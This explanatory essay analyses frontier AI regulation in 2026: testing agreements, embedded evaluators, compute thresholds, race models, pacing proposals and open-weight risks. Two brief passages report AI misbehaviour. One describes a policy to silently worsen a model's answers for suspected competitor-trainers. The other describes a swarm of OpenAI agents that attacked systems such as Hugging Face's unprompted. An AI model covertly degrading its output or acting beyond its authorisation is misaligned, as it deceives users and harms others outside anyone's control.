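Testing in the United States is voluntary. CAISI, the government's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers may give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do if misused (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). In June President Trump ordered a broader voluntary framework, under which the government may examine a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

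A voluntary system works only if the government knows whom to invite. If there were only five developers, one meeting would reach them all. In August the White House explained the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies but kept it private. Nolan (2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without having seen the framework.

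Developers are easier to find because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, and a few companies own most of the data centres. A government could ask those companies who their biggest customers are, even if there were fifty such customers.

Inspection depends on people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. He compared them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access in October. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators*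 (Anthropic, 2026). Redactions can still hide a great deal, as METR's October report on Anthropic's research showed.

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI, so one nonprofit already works inside two of the three leaders. An evaluator with so few possible clients can't easily risk offending one. With fifty developers and many evaluators, companies might choose the most lenient one. The Decoder reports that in June Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent such "evaluator shopping".

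Fines affect large and small firms very differently. New York's new law allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, and OpenAI takes in that much revenue about every 13 minutes. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is about $1.2 billion for OpenAI, while for a start-up with €20 million in annual sales it is three quarters of a year's revenue.

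### Whom the laws cover

Most laws on frontier models determine which companies they cover by training compute, revenue or both. Regulators can estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run, before anyone knows what the model can do.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, with the strictest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
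| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, and annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever their revenue | Risk assessment, testing and incident reports |

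The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (both 2026) describe the two newer state laws.

Five companies almost certainly meet both American conditions now: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia easily meet the revenue condition and train their own models, but they may not have trained one above 10^26 FLOP. The strictest state rules therefore apply to between five and eight firms. The European threshold is a tenth as high and has no revenue condition, so it probably also covers several followers that sell in Europe, including some Chinese ones.

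A revenue test exempts universities and small companies, but it can also miss a rich start-up funded by investors, such as Safe Superintelligence. That company could train an enormous model and still avoid the strictest American duties until it earned enough revenue.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will pass the compute thresholds by the end of each year, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

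| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

These are counts of models, not companies. If the median for 2026 is right, and five to eight firms trained all the models above 10^26 FLOP, each firm has released three to five of them on average.

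Kumar and Manning assumed that the world's computing power for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent. Their method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI counted. It also reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but that is weaker evidence because they fitted the method to data from those years.

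Kumar and Manning's forecast includes a guess about concentration. If the largest training run takes half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can work at that scale, while a share of 5 percent leaves room for twenty. They leaned towards the lower shares because they expected more developers at the top, and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. Of these, only xAI has stayed near the top. If the field keeps narrowing, their counts will probably turn out too high.

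A regulator could instead cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning expect this threshold to catch a median of 14 to 16 new models every year until 2028. The workload would be steady, but the threshold would rise as companies trained larger models, and a model that can help somebody build a weapon could drop out of coverage without becoming any safer. Kumar and Manning note that the choice of threshold depends partly on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its place relative to the frontier.

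### Cheaper training gets under a threshold

As budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold, but better methods also let developers build dangerous models that stay below it. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, has a dangerous ability. The table uses four published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Same ability for under 10^26 FLOP | Same ability for under 10^25 FLOP |
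|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | after 19 months | after 46 months |
| 6 times | after 11 months | after 26 months |
| 10 times | after 8 months | after 20 months |
| 16 times | after 7 months | after 17 months |

At the middle rates, a follower could match the model in less than a year while staying below the American threshold. This has nearly happened with the European threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about eight months behind the frontier, was trained with an estimated 3 percent less compute than that threshold.

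The European Union can change its threshold, but lowering it would bring in many harmless models. Lawmakers could instead define coverage by what a model can do, though someone would then have to test every candidate first. Proposals for US federal law have been vague on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on measuring models, defining thresholds or choosing assessors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

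### Why more developers could be more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known case that extra developers add danger. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so cutting precautions improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team hates to lose.

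If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the level of safety follows from three steps.

1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. It therefore loses ε/n.
3. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

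When more teams compete, a careful team is less likely to win, so each team has less to lose by taking risks. The table gives the chance of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 10, calculated from the paper's formulas. At this μ, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as raising its capability by a tenth of the full range.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
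|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |
| 50 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 80.5% |

Going from five teams to fifty raises the chance of disaster in every case. Going from two teams to five lowers it when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The danger is greater when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With five fully informed teams, halving the enmity between them lowers the chance of disaster from 21.9 to 11.7 percent.

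All fifty teams in the model have a real chance of winning, which isn't true of fifty actual developers. When everyone knows everyone's capability, how safely the leader acts depends only on its margin over the second team. A close second therefore matters much more than many teams half a year behind. On that reading, the danger today depends on the about three leaders and hardly changes with the number of companies behind them. The model also has a single prize, whereas OpenAI had the early lead in language models and lost it.

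*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes an opposite force, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and Amodei writes that those rivals then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the field. The incidents of 2026 suggest that this force has not been strong enough so far.

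Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge, but American law presumes that a merger between two of today's leaders would be illegal.

### What can go wrong with only a few

When there are few developers, regulators depend on a handful of companies for information and expertise, and those companies can easily agree on what to ask for. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety at the White House. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The companies are to police themselves, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Two weeks earlier, Noah (2026) had warned in *There's a Right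 Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

A second worry is private power. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. It reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski objects that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He proposes a research commons with its own large computing budget, so that scientists can work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies, which makes the commons more useful for checking the leaders than for replacing them.

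A third danger is that one fault affects everyone. Suppose all developers have the same number of users, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious failure every year. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 41 percent with five developers and 99.5 percent with fifty. But each failure affects a fifth of users with five developers and a fiftieth with fifty, so failures affect an average of 10 percent of users a year either way.

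Whether an industry of five developers or one of fifty is safer therefore depends on the kind of failure. Fifty are far worse if a single uncontrolled system could do catastrophic harm. Five are worse if the fear is that hospitals and banks lose their AI systems on the same day, because the chance that more than half of the developers fail in a given year is about 1 percent with five and practically zero with fifty.

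In practice, failures are correlated across developers. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including Hugging Face's, and Amodei says that similar but milder incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Developers use similar training methods, and many of those behind the leaders build on published weights or train on a leading model's answers. Fifty developers whose models derive from the same three models could share the flaws of those three.

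### The pacing dispute of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets this as controlling when developers in a given country may build AI above a specified capability level. Daniel Eth, quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the car.

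Amodei took up the idea in September, citing the OpenAI incident and the faster progress since the summer. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then reaching an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wanted an extra year or two to study current models, which he thinks are advanced enough for researchers to learn how AI goes wrong.

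Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or release. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks.

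The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the reception elsewhere was cool. Congress had passed no AI legislation eleven weeks after the first essay.

### Why the leaders can't simply agree to slow down

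An agreement would be easiest to reach among three leaders, but agreements among the few firms that dominate a market also face the most suspicion under competition law. Felstead (2026) explains the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds, including agreements among competitors to limit output, as illegal without hearing any justification. A pause could look very much like an agreement to limit output.

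The risk depends on the design. In a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses, and other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions.

| Version | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
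| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Intermediate, since one firm's failed test still limits another's output |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High |

The features that make a pause trustworthy, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. The companies cannot count on safety as a defence, because the Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument when an engineers' society claimed that competitive bidding endangered the public. Even if federal officials promised not to sue, private plaintiffs could seek triple damages and state attorneys general could bring their own cases.

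Officials could publish guidance on which safety agreements courts should weigh rather than condemn. Felstead thinks a statute would be cleaner, because companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. This is a strong argument for choosing the kind of law Amodei supports over voluntary pacing, whatever the merits of his specific proposals.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that its requirements impose fixed costs that a big laboratory can absorb but the makers of thousands of small custom models cannot. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics of a slowdown also worry it would entrench the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026)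 agrees that an uncontrolled race is dangerous but points out that Amodei, who is proposing to limit its speed, runs the leading company.

Fixed oversight costs burden smaller firms more. If evaluators, audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, they would take about 0.1 percent of OpenAI's revenue and 10 percent of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales. A revenue threshold like California's mostly solves this for now, but it will work less well as training gets cheaper, because a regulator that wants to keep covering the same dangerous abilities will have to include smaller and smaller firms.

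A compulsory wait before using a new model would slow leaders more than followers. Suppose a new model would make a leader's research 50 percent faster, and the law forbids the leader from using it for the first three months. The leader makes three months of progress in that time instead of four and a half, so it loses a month and a half of its lead. That is a large loss for a company only two to four months ahead of the best open-weight models. A follower without such a model would lose nothing.

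A fixed limit on capability would be better for incumbents than either of these rules. Followers would reach the limit too, which would probably lower prices, but they could not overtake the leaders. In office software and databases, newcomers won customers by selling something better or different when the technology changed. Under a lasting limit, developers would compete on price, distribution and existing contracts, which all favour large companies. A temporary wait is therefore much less likely than a permanent limit to entrench the leaders.

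Sacks has also attacked the idea of a testing agency, a "DMV for AI" as quoted in Fortune (2026), after the American offices that issue driving licences. He expects it to cause long queues and handicap America against China. Queues are a real risk with fifty developers but a small one with five, since two teams could test everything five developers released. Whether testing would handicap America depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and whether they keep publishing their weights.

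### Weights that nobody can recall

The developer of a closed model can repair it or switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous, but once a model's weights are public, anyone with a copy can keep running it and can train it to ignore its safeguards. Everyone else therefore has to prepare during the capability lag, the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. For building complete cyberattacks, that lag was about five months, from Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3.

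Defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers get a comparable one. They have more time to do this when a leading developer gives them early access, and less when it keeps a finished model secret. Biological weapons are harder to defend against, because preparing a vaccine or a stockpile takes much longer than updating software.

Governments can also control large-scale hosting. A hundred copies of Kimi K3, enough for a large swarm of agents, would need at least 1,800 H100 chips. Few criminals own that many, and cloud companies could check who is renting them. But a group that needs only one copy can run it on three servers that no official would notice. This control weakens over time as smaller models catch up.

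The last chance to intervene is before a model's weights are released. A law could require developers to leave dangerous material out of training, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. It could also require months of paid access before the weights come out, instead of the twelve days Moonshot chose, so that the developer could watch for misuse while it could still withdraw the model. The delay would give the developer longer to earn money before rivals could host its model, so some companies might not mind it.

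### A ban in one country

Some American politicians want to ban open-weight models. The argument for a ban is that users can strip out the safeguards, which puts cyber and biological abilities within reach of more people. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that open models "potentially present a higher risk", although he wants tests for every powerful model, not only open ones. On the other side, Sacks accuses Amodei of thinking frontier AI is too powerful to distribute. Konwinski argues that safety depends on many researchers finding mistakes, which they can't do with closed models.

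An American ban on publishing model weights would stop Amazon, Thinking Machines, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Moonshot in China, which publishes the strongest public weights. Attackers abroad could still download those weights, while American researchers would lose the models that American companies publish.

Congress could go further and forbid American cloud companies to host Chinese models. That would be much easier to enforce, since a few companies run most of the data centres. It would also remove the main free substitute for the leaders' mid-range products, so American customers would probably pay more and the market would become more concentrated. Banning only models that fail a specific test, wherever they come from, would do less of this damage.

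All ten developers in December's list are American or Chinese. The American and Chinese governments could therefore regulate nearly everyone who trains such models, whether there are five developers or fifty, although each would have reason to suspect the other of cheating. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. So far the two countries have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
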